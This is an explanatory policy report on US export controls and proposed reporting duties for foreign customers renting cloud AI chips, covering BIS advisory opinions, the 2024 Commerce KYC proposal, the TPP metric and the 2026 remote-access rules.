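# Mandatory reporting of foreign use of cloud AI chips: feasibility, scope and effects on international users

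## Renting AI chips across borders and why export law did not reach it

Advanced AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic for training and running large AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China, chiefly by requiring exporters to get a licence, or government approval, before shipping them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these restrictions under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology, including those with military uses.

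BIS wrote its export rules for items that move. But a company can rent time on a chip in another country and use it over the internet, so the chip never moves. One response is mandatory reporting, which legally requires cloud providers, data centres or chip exporters to identify foreign users and disclose them to the government. As of December 2026, the United States has some reporting requirements in force, all attached to chip exports. A broader requirement for cloud providers has been proposed but never adopted.

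The industry calls such rentals infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer rents raw computing, storage or networking, and chooses and runs the software itself. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, notes that the line between IaaS and services that come with more software has long been blurry, which makes it hard to draft a law that covers only one of them. He also puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at two-thirds of the cloud market and about six in ten of the world's AI data centres. A US reporting duty could therefore reach a great deal of capacity through three companies, though they may not know who is using it.

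### From chip maker to user

In a hypothetical rental, an American chip maker sells a thousand chips to a leasing company in Singapore. The leasing company installs them in Malaysia, in a building whose operator supplies space, power and cooling. An American cloud provider takes the machines on a long lease, installs software that divides them among users, and sells access. A Japanese reseller buys a block of that access and resells it to a small Singapore company whose ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters in Beijing. An engineer in Shenzhen logs in from a laptop and starts the computing job.

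The chips move only at the start of the rental chain. After that, the parties exchange contracts, payments, logins and data, any of which may cross a border. Many real chains are shorter, because a large cloud company can own the chips, run the building and sell directly to the user, but chains can also be longer.

| Party | What it knows about the user | What it knows about the job |
|---|---|---|
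| Chip maker | Its own buyer and the delivery address | Nothing |
| Chip owner | The cloud provider that leases the machines | Nothing |
| Data-centre operator | Its tenant | How much power the machines draw |
| Cloud provider | The reseller's account, and the network addresses that connect | How many chips run and for how long; usually not the program or the data |
| Reseller | Who signed the contract and who pays | The size of the order |
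| Customer | Its own staff and its own parent | Everything |
| Engineer | Everything | Everything |

The chip maker and the big cloud provider are the parties a government can most easily find, but they know the least about the user. The customer knows everything but may have good reason to keep quiet. Because the reseller knows more about the customer's identity and the cloud provider knows more about the workload, a report that covers both has to draw on two firms' files, in this case in two countries.

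### What counted as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export under the EAR as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" of an item, the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States (which lawyers call a deemed export), or the transfer of certain spacecraft. A companion definition covers reexport, which means sending an item from one foreign country to another.

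Sending the chips from the United States to Malaysia therefore fits the definition, and trucking them on to a third country would be a reexport. The engineer's login does not fit, because no item moves and the engineer is not in the United States. The engineer also learns no controlled technology. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a "release" as an inspection that reveals technology or source code, or an exchange of it in speech or writing, and someone who sends data to a chip and gets results back learns nothing about how to build the chip. The wording of the export definition dates from June 2016, six years before BIS wrote its controls on AI chips.

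BIS had already answered the question directly in an advisory opinion, its written reply to a company that asks how the rules apply to its business. In October 2008 a company asked about "grid and cloud computing", then a new industry. BIS (2009) replied on 13 January 2009 that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

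The company had also asked whether a provider must find out its users' nationality, and BIS answered that the provider "is not required to inquire about the nationality of the customer". This half of the opinion is the bigger obstacle to reporting on foreign users, because a provider that never asks about nationality has no such information to report.

BIS did set some limits. A provider that sends a user non-public software or manuals for operating the system is exporting them. A provider also needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Being aware of a high probability that it will do so counts as knowing. Treasury sanctions apply separately. None of these rules required a licence for training an ordinary AI model.

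If an engineer in Shenzhen trains a model on chips in Virginia and downloads it, data leaves the United States. BIS dealt with this by asking who the exporter would be. It reasoned that the cloud provider is not the exporter, at least when it is not acting as the user's agent, because the user gets the main benefit of sending the data out. The foreign user is not the exporter either, because an exporter has to be a person in the United States. On this reasoning, data can go abroad without anyone counting as its exporter.

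One part of the letter shows that export controls already covered some remote use, contrary to the usual account. Exporters could ship certain computers abroad without an individual licence under License Exception APP, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not access them "either physically or computationally". BIS excused cloud services from that condition only where nobody could tell which of many machines a user was on at a given moment. That practical obstacle looks much weaker when a customer rents a fixed cluster of AI chips for months, because the provider can identify exactly which machines the customer is using. BIS also warned that any change in the facts might change the obligations. Still, the letter's main answer was that renting out capacity ships nothing. That answer does not depend on how the machines are arranged, and the industry relied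 on it.

### The later opinions and the 2023 reply

BIS returned to the subject twice in the next five years. Its index, *Advisory Opinions*, lists "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" under 11 January 2011. That opinion concerned the provider's staff rather than its customers. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), it meant that providers did not need deemed-export licences for their foreign IT administrators.

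The other request came from a company that let users run software on its servers without downloading it. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the agency's 2009 reasoning and found "no export of software". It reached the same result for foreign government users of restricted encryption programs, as long as the program stayed on a server in the United States. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing soon afterwards, thought the guidance was now complete and that providers could serve customers abroad without needing export authorisation.

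That position was easy to defend while customers were renting ordinary servers, but it became much harder to defend once the United States began to keep AI chips from China. Before BIS revised its chip controls in October 2023, a commenter pointed out that Chinese computing work could move to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States, and asked what BIS intended in light of the 2009 and 2011 opinions. BIS (2023) replied that it was "also concerned regarding the potential for China to use IaaS solutions" to undermine the controls, and that it "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response". It did not withdraw the opinions, but it asked cloud providers and others to comment on further rules, including know-your-customer requirements.

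In the same 2023 rule, BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China, and it extended the licence requirement to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they were. The Singapore company in the example would therefore have needed a licence to buy the most powerful chips, but not to rent them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, likewise says that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to places where shipping the chips would have needed a licence.

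BIS acted on the gap three years after that reply. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre when the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Renting is still not in itself an export. BIS attached the condition to the hardware, much as it had once done with License Exception APP. The legality of the older deals may now be in dispute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's statements about the legal status of some past deployments "contestable".

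### How the rules measure a chip

Any rule about AI chips needs a way to say which chips, and how many. The EAR's measure is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS introduced in 2023 after exporters complained that there were several ways to do the previous calculation. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the industry counts that as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

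For example, the data sheet for Nvidia's H200 lists 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but that figure relies on a shortcut for skipping zeros, which the TPP calculation excludes. Without the shortcut, the rate is 1,979 trillion, which already counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations. Multiplying that by 8, the bit length, gives a TPP of 15,832. The TPP is the same for 16-bit numbers because the bit length doubles while the chip's speed halves.

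The strictest category in the 2023 rule starts at a TPP of 4,800, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that. The category also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per unit of area is high enough. BIS added this density test because buyers could otherwise avoid the limit by buying a larger number of smaller chips.

TPP adds up across chips. The November 2026 rule applies above an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, which takes 758 H200s to exceed. But TPP measures speed and doesn't account for how long the chips are used. A customer who rents 700 H200s for a year stays under the threshold but can do about 45 times as much computing as a customer who exceeds it by renting 800 for a week.

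### Check, record, report, licence

People who argue about "know-your-customer rules for the cloud" often mean different duties. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the provider finds out who the customer is and who owns it. In the example, the Japanese reseller would ask the Singapore company for its registration papers and trace its ownership to Beijing. Record-keeping means that the provider then keeps information such as those papers, the invoices and the login times. The government sees these records only if it asks for them and has the legal power to do so.

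A mandatory reporting rule requires a report to the government whether or not an official has asked about that customer, but the service can start without approval. A licence requirement blocks the deal until the government approves it. The likelihood of approval can vary a lot. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review but kept the licence requirement.

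A government can impose any of these without the others, but some combinations work poorly. Officials who receive a report without a real check get whatever name the customer typed into a form, and they have nothing to inspect later if a check was done but not recorded.

The official labels do not always separate reporting from licensing either. In 2023 BIS let exporters send certain less powerful chips to China without a licence if they notified it first. But BIS then took 25 days to review the notice with other agencies and could tell the exporter that the exemption was not available, so the notification worked much like a licence application. Under the November 2026 rule, by contrast, some companies can report instead of getting a licence. BIS now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but waives it for companies with a US headquarters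 or ultimate parent if certain reporting requirements are met.

The table lists the main US measures by type and status as of December 2026. The dates and status of the bills come from Hamamoto (2026), *Does letting someone use a GPU over the network count*.

| Date | Measure | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2009 | BIS advisory opinion on cloud computing | Guidance | Narrower since November 2026 |
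| 25 October 2023 | BIS revision of the chip controls | Licence | In force, with later amendments |
| 29 January 2024 | Commerce Department proposal on foreign IaaS customers | KYC check and report | Proposed |
| 9 September 2024 | Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 8152 (House passage) | Bill on control of remote access | Lapsed |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Licence | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
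| 17 December 2025 | S. 3519 (introduction in the Senate) | Bill on control of remote access | Pending |
| 12 January 2026 | Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683 (House passage) | Bill on control of remote access | Pending in the Senate |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS rule on chips for China and Macau | Licence, with disclosures | In force |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS rule on remote access | Licence, with customer checks and some reports | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |

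## The 2024 US proposal: identify foreign customers and report large training runs

The broadest reporting duty the United States has proposed grew out of a policy against hacking rather than export controls. President Trump issued Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), built on an earlier declaration that cyberattacks from abroad were a national emergency. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Foreign hackers were renting American servers briefly and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up.

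Commerce asked for early comments in September 2021. According to Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal security rules, the department sent a draft to the White House for review in August 2023. About eleven weeks later, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on AI, which required providers to report when a foreign person rented computing power to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers too. Commerce combined these requirements with its earlier draft in one proposed rule, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January 2024. The AI parts must have gone in during the White House review, so the public had no early chance to comment on them.

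The duties would fall on any US person that offers IaaS, including a US reseller of another company's capacity, but not on a US provider's foreign subsidiaries. Commerce's definition of IaaS covers free trials, whole machines, shares of machines, and even proxy and content delivery services. Most of the customers that providers would have to check would therefore never train a large AI model.

### The customer check

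Each provider would write and follow a customer identification programme, a procedure for finding out who its foreign customers are. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a copy of the regulation in a database of AI policy documents, sets out the programme's minimum contents. The provider would first work out which applicants are foreign. If a customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, the other requirements would not apply, though the provider would have to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be American.

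From a foreign applicant, the provider would collect:

- the full legal or business name and the address;
- the places from which the customer will use the service;
- for a company, the jurisdiction whose law it is organised under and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a virtual currency wallet;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses that connect to the account, with the date and time of each access.

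A beneficial owner is an individual who owns at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercises "substantial control" over it. Commerce asked commenters how to define substantial control. Providers would identify individuals under this test, whereas the later chip rules depend on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. For the Singapore company in the earlier example, the provider might record a founder in Beijing, or an executive if nobody owns a quarter of the business. The minimum information providers would have to collect does not include the name of the Beijing parent company.

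The provider could verify this information with documents, by other means, or both, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. Providers would be expected to verify customers before opening their accounts. But the proposal would also let a provider set terms, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring, under which a customer could use an account before its identity was confirmed. Commerce asked whether it should allow this.

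The provider would keep the identifying details, a copy or description of any documents, and a note of how it resolved discrepancies. It would hold these records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

Each provider would send Commerce an annual certification of its programme, describing its verification methods, giving its number of customers and listing its foreign resellers. The provider would also report how many accounts belonged to foreign customers it had not verified, when each of those accounts opened and when it would close them if the customers remained unverified. Commerce could also demand the written programme within ten days, run its own assessment or request an audit. It would learn a good deal about how well each provider checks its customers without learning who they are.

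### Reaching foreign resellers through their supplier

Commerce has little direct authority over foreign resellers, so the proposal relies on the US providers that supply them. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a US provider would have to require every foreign reseller to run a programme that met the same standards for identity checks and records. The provider would also have to notify Commerce before supplying a new reseller, collect the reseller's information, and file a certification for it every year.

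If the provider received evidence that a reseller had no working programme, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem. Commerce asked about the "contractual difficulties" of dropping a reseller that did not comply.

The penalties give the provider a reason to act against its own business partner. The maximum civil penalty per violation is the greater of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For a $50 million computing contract, the maximum would be $100 million. A wilful violation would be a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

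### When a provider would owe a training report

A provider would have to report when it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction, meaning one by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Because the definition includes transactions that "could result" in training, the duty could begin before any training does. As in export law, "knowledge" would include awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, and officials could infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

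The regulation includes four examples. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on a US provider's machines. In another, a US company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in computing credits. This is covered if the US company has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model. A job that starts out too small is covered if changes during training make it large enough to qualify. If a US company trains the model for a foreign client in a building owned by someone else, the US company files the report, not the building's owner.

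The proposal would require each provider to describe, in an annual certification, its tools and procedures for detecting a covered training run, but it does not order providers to monitor what customers run. A provider with no such tools would have to disclose that to Commerce. Still, an honest provider that can see only that a cluster is busy might never acquire "knowledge" of a covered run.

### Which models count

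The definition covers models that could aid or automate parts of a cyberattack, such as finding software vulnerabilities, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or spreading disinformation. The model must also have the technical features of a "dual-use foundation model", such as broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters, or other "technical parameters of concern". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could capture transactions involving every sufficiently large model, since almost any capable general-purpose model can write a persuasive email.

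The proposal does not set the technical threshold that would, in practice, determine which training runs must be reported. Commerce planned to publish the threshold later in interpretive rules and update it as technology changed, so commenters had to judge the reporting duty without knowing how many training runs it would cover.

The executive order did supply an interim figure. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), until Commerce set its own conditions, a model would count if its training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met all of these conditions:

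- the machines are physically together in a single data centre;
- the network connecting them runs at more than 100 gigabits per second;
- the cluster has a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A cluster that barely met the speed condition would need at least 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the threshold. It would take longer in practice because real training is well below the theoretical maximum speed.

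Only a very large cluster meets the speed condition of 10^20 operations per second. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so reaching that speed takes about 50,500 of them. It takes about 101,000 if 16-bit operations are counted instead, and the order does not specify which to count.

The interim test had an obvious gap. A foreign customer with 25,000 H200s in one building would fall short of the speed condition on either count. Yet it could perform 10^26 operations in about two months if it used 8-bit arithmetic and kept the chips at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. A customer could also avoid the test by splitting the work between two data centres. The same order was stricter with American developers, whose interim test for reporting models was 10^26 operations with no cluster condition. Commerce could have closed the gap by writing its own conditions, but it never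 wrote them.

### What goes in the report

A training report would repeat the identity details from the customer file and add the ultimate beneficial owner and the place from which the training request came. It would then describe the run:

- the estimated number of computational operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the model of the main AI chip;
- policies for storing and protecting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds;
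- any security breach or insider incident in the past four years that led to unauthorised access to model weights or source code, or to other major damage.

A cloud provider knows which chips it has rented out, and it can estimate the number of operations from the size and length of the order. It usually doesn't know how its customer protects model weights or whether an employee has ever stolen any. It would have to ask the customer and then certify the answer as "true, correct, and complete". Commerce estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which seems too low because the form covers four years of the customer's security incidents.

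The preamble, which explains the regulation, lists only the customer's identifying details and the existence of the run. The security questions appear in the regulation itself.

### One training run through a reseller

Suppose Commerce had adopted the rule with the order's interim threshold. The Singapore company from the earlier example wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It rents 60,000 H200s in one data centre from the Japanese reseller, which gets them from the American provider. At 40 per cent of the chips' maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the run takes about seven weeks. The parties sign a contract that includes the size of the run on 1 March, and training starts the next day.

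| Date | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before supplying the reseller | American provider | Files a certification with Commerce on the reseller's identification programme |
| February | Japanese reseller | Verifies the Singapore company and its beneficial owners, and keeps the records |
| 1 March | Reseller and customer | Sign the contract, which is a covered transaction |
| By 16 March | Japanese reseller | Sends the training report to the American provider |
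| By 31 March | American provider | Files the reseller's report with Commerce |
| 20 April | Singapore company | Finishes training |
| 20 April | Commerce | Asks the provider for more information |
| By 5 May | American provider | Files a follow-up report |

If the American provider's staff knew about the run, the provider would have to file its own report by 16 March. If anyone discovered a mistake in a report, a correction would be due within 15 days.

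Nobody in this example needs permission. By 31 March the training is more than half done, and Commerce's follow-up question arrives on the day the training ends. Officials would learn from the report that a foreign company had trained a powerful model, and probably which individuals were behind it, but they would have little chance to intervene.

The American provider's deadline could also pass before the provider or the reseller knew there was anything to report. If the Singapore company hid the size of the run and the reseller found out on 10 April, the reseller would have until 25 April to report. But the provider's 30 days run from the transaction, so its deadline would have been 31 March.

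### Blocking accounts, and the exemption

The proposal would also let Commerce prohibit or set conditions on accounts for people in a particular country if a significant number of people there were obtaining or reselling US IaaS for malicious cyber activity. Commerce could do the same to a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. It would have to consult other departments and weigh the harm to legitimate business and to US providers' competitiveness. A restriction would last up to 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

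Under the regulation, providers would not have to act on a restriction until 180 days after Commerce's decision, although according to the preamble it would take effect 30 days after publication. A 180-day delay would give the target ample time to move, since it can change servers in an afternoon.

Both powers concern cyberattacks, so Commerce could not use them just because a foreign company had trained a very large model. After assessing a provider, Commerce could recommend ways to reduce the risk from foreign training runs, or review the transactions under separate rules on technology supply chains.

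A provider could avoid the customer identification requirements by setting up an approved programme against abuse. It would list warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, then watch for them and respond. Senior management would have to approve and oversee the programme. In deciding whether to grant the exemption, Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and joined an industry consortium for sharing threat data. Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time.

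An exempt provider would still have to file training reports, which include a foreign customer's name, payment details and beneficial owners, even though it would not have had to collect that information when the account opened. It would also be exempt from the annual certification, in which other providers must explain how they detect training runs. Large providers seem the most likely to qualify, since they already have teams that deal with abuse, and they are also the most likely to host such runs.

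### What Commerce thought it would cost

BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 providers. The low figure covers a core group of companies that offer IaaS in the United States. The high figure adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers that the Census Bureau counted in 2020, though Commerce thought most of them do not resell cloud services.

The annual cost to the industry came out at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, with one-off expenses spread over ten years. Much of that enormous range comes from the uncertainty about how many firms would have to comply. In the high estimate, about 84 per cent of the money goes on checking new customers and keeping the programmes up to date:

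| Task | Low estimate per year | High estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Developing a programme | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking new customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the programme | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certifications | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Handling reseller and training reports | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |

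(These figures spread the one-off costs at a 7 per cent discount rate. The $270,672 total uses 3 per cent.)

The estimate for checking customers assumes that each firm opens 100 to 1,000 relevant accounts a year and spends 20 minutes, or $39, on each. Commerce described the market as dominated by four large providers, and 1,000 foreign accounts a year looks far too low for them. At $39 each, checking a million accounts would cost a provider $39 million, though it would presumably automate most of the work. The estimate includes only new accounts, while the rule also covers existing customers. It also leaves out any sales that US providers might lose, and it excludes foreign resellers' costs because those would fall on foreign companies.

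The estimate of the government's costs also contains an arithmetic error. Commerce expected 500 notifications, with two officials each spending ten hours on every one at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1,023,000, not the $409,200 it printed. Commerce said it lacked the data to quantify the benefits.

### Objections and answers

Commerce responded only to the 21 comments on its 2021 notice, which came two years before anyone had proposed the training report. Commenters generally supported verifying customers, but some thought the rule would fail because skilled hackers can get around identity checks. Commerce recorded this objection without answering it directly. The objection is serious because hackers who already use stolen identities can open accounts with them. It applies less to a company that wants tens of thousands of chips for weeks, because a customer that large has to sign contracts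 and make large payments.

Most commenters expected the costs to be substantial. They also reported that providers had no standard set of customer data, though most required an email address and a payment method. In response, Commerce let each provider design its own checks and offered the exemption, which some commenters had opposed as contrary to the order's purpose. It excluded foreign subsidiaries after commenters argued that including them would exceed the order. When commenters raised European and Californian privacy law, Commerce replied that those laws either did not protect the information or exempted it.

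Others warned that the power to block accounts would send foreign customers to cloud companies based outside the United States. Commerce required itself to consider competitive harm before using the power. That limits how often it would block accounts, but does little to reassure a foreign customer choosing a provider without knowing whether its country will be next.

The comment period on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, submitted twelve pages that day. Agencies normally answer such comments when they issue a final rule, but the Commerce Department has not issued one.

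### Where the proposal stands in late 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but Executive Order 13984 remains in force. In March 2026 he extended the underlying cyber emergency for another year. The White House notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), names both orders but marks only Executive Order 14110 as revoked.

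The revocation did not by itself withdraw the proposal, but it ended the presidential instruction to require training reports and the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers verify their customers. Commerce still has a presidential instruction to make US providers verify their foreign customers and keep records, and it can still restrict accounts.

Commerce could try to justify those parts under Executive Order 13984, which is still in force. The proposal's formal list of legal authorities includes that order and omits the revoked Executive Order 14110. Executive Order 13984 also refers to people who sublease cloud services, which gives Commerce an argument for covering a reseller's customers. Its case for requiring training reports is weaker, because Commerce attributes them to the revoked order in the proposal's preamble.

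Commerce does not seem to be hurrying to finish the rule. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three priorities for BIS: replacing the AI Diffusion Rule with a new framework for AI exports, creating a process for adding products to the copper tariffs, and loosening export controls on drones. MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026) reported the same plans on 20 July 2026. The cloud proposal is not on the list, but the statement covers only the most important rules, so this does not mean that Commerce has formally abandoned it. Nearly three years after publication, it remains a proposal, and no provider has to file a training report under it.

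## The 2026 US chip rules: lists of remote users, reports and licences

While the cloud proposal sat unfinished, BIS began to collect some of the same information through export licensing. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries, so BIS can ask who will eventually use the chips before it approves a shipment. It did this in two rules in 2026. Under these rules, BIS learns about a data centre's foreign customers only when someone wants to buy chips. The data centre gives the information to the exporter, which passes it to BIS. Neither rule requires cloud providers to tell the government who their foreign customers are.

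### The January rule: a customer list for a better chance of approval

The January 2026 rule covers chip exports to China and Macau. BIS previously reviewed licence applications for these exports under a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refused them. It now reviews them case by case when the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X both qualify.

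Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau get the easier review. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for exports to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. A Beijing firm therefore has a better chance of getting H200s delivered to Beijing than to its subsidiary in Singapore.

In return, the exporter has to certify nine things. Several of them protect American buyers. For example, the total TPP of a chip model sent to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers have received, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment. Four of the nine concern remote access:

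- The exporter confirms that certain barred parties will not get remote access to the chips. These include military and military-intelligence users, some sanctioned parties, and organisations on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive US goods.
- It obtains a description of the KYC procedures that the ultimate consignee, the company finally receiving the chips, uses to keep those parties out, and it gives the description to BIS.
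- It gives BIS a list of "any intended" remote users of IaaS who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places.
- If the consignee or end user rents out computing power, the exporter verifies limits on what happens to the models that people train on the chips.

Of the requirements now in force, the list of remote users comes closest to a report on who uses cloud AI chips. But it covers only chips in China or Macau, so most of the users listed will be Chinese customers of a Chinese cloud company. A French company renting the same chips would not be listed, because France is not one of the eight places. The Singapore company from the earlier example would not be listed either, because its rented chips are in Malaysia and sending them there does not require this kind of licence.

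The rule sets no minimum size for a listed user, so a student in Shanghai who plans to rent one H200 for an afternoon belongs on the list, as does a company that plans to rent a thousand. The word "intended" narrows the list slightly, because a data centre can't name customers it doesn't yet know about. Cloud customers change, but the rule doesn't require the list to be updated after the chips arrive. Unless BIS adds that requirement as a condition of a particular licence, the list shows only which users the data centre planned to serve as of one date.

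The rule's KYC procedures are also less specific than the 2024 proposal's customer check. The rule's preamble calls for "rigorous" procedures, but the rule doesn't specify which details a data centre must collect or how it must verify them.

### Limits on the trained models

The exporter must also verify that the consignee and its IaaS customers will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to any end user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS authorises the transfer. They also must not give a barred party direct or indirect remote access to "any algorithm trained on the AI commodities".

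Taken literally, this restriction is very broad. A Chinese developer that trains a model on rented H200s could not publish the weights without BIS's permission, because publishing them transfers them to everybody. Running a public chatbot would be risky too, since the developer can't easily stop a military laboratory from opening an account under another name. But the condition applies only where the consignee or end user provides IaaS. A developer that buys its own H200s and rents none of them out could publish the same model without breaching the condition, though the model would seem to be just as dangerous.

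### From the data centre's files to BIS

Suppose an American exporter sells H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. The information travels like this:

1. The cloud company's customers tell it who they are and who owns them.
2. The cloud company draws up the list of intended remote users and describes its KYC procedures.
3. The exporter collects both and certifies that the conditions are met.
4. The exporter files the certification through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system, before the chips leave the United States.
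5. BIS and the other reviewing agencies decide whether to approve the licence.

The rule lets the exporter get the list from any party to the transaction that knows the remote users, so a reseller could supply part of it. The exporter can do little to check what it receives. It would be certifying a foreign company's statements about its customers, some of which the company may have accepted without checking. BIS plans to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of the certifications by whatever methods it chooses, though the customers' files and the machines are in China.

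The exporter can also get the easier review by promising to submit the certification before export. BIS could therefore decide on an application before seeing the names.

BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. This estimate can't include much time for finding out who owns a cloud company's customers.

Legally, this is a licence requirement with disclosures attached. An exporter may leave out the list, but its application then faces the presumption of denial. Even an exporter that discloses everything has no right to approval.

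### The validated end-user programme

An older programme would have placed reporting duties on data centres themselves. In October 2024 BIS created a data-centre version of its validated end-user (VEU) authorisation. The government approves a foreign customer in advance, so exporters can ship to it without applying for a licence each time. According to BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, the approval covers almost any controlled item a data centre needs, including AI chips.

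According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an operator needed approval from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. It might also have to accept inspections, commit to extensive physical and digital security, and meet reporting requirements "specific to data center operations". The host government might have to give assurances too.

BIS revised the programme in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A notice on export filing codes, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, describes the new "universal" version. This version let a company that owned its computing capacity build data centres anywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5 under a single authorisation, if it stayed within limits on how much of its TPP it placed in each region.

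The programme also regulated what customers did with the chips. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations from August 2026, fine-tuning a controlled model (training it further) could use no more than 25 per cent of the operations used to train the original. An approved data centre could rent out chips for inference, or running a finished model, unless the United States also restricted such rentals at home.

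These duties do not seem to have survived. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that the November 2026 rule removed the data-centre VEU framework from the EAR. The evidence is thin, because Gayed writes for investors and BIS's summary of the rule does not mention the programme. The original version of the programme is also three months older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so repealing that rule need not have ended it. If Gayed is right, BIS has given up a source of reports from data-centre operators, who are much closer to the users than exporters are.

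Gayed also reports that BIS deleted the EAR's definition of "model weights". That would leave the January rule's restriction on transferring weights in force but its main term undefined.

### The November rule: renting as a use of the chip

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, still dealt with purchases of chips and did not mention renting. Exporters had asked whether they needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China, now that BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS said they did, because the requirement dated from November 2023 and did not depend on the later rule. It added that genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

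The November 2026 rule took effect on 19 November, three days after BIS made the text public. BIS has to interpret and enforce the rule, but it says in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department wrote the text and directed the work on it.

The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence" or "AI", because Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", requires it. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip, and the term "SI" does not indicate how capable a model is.

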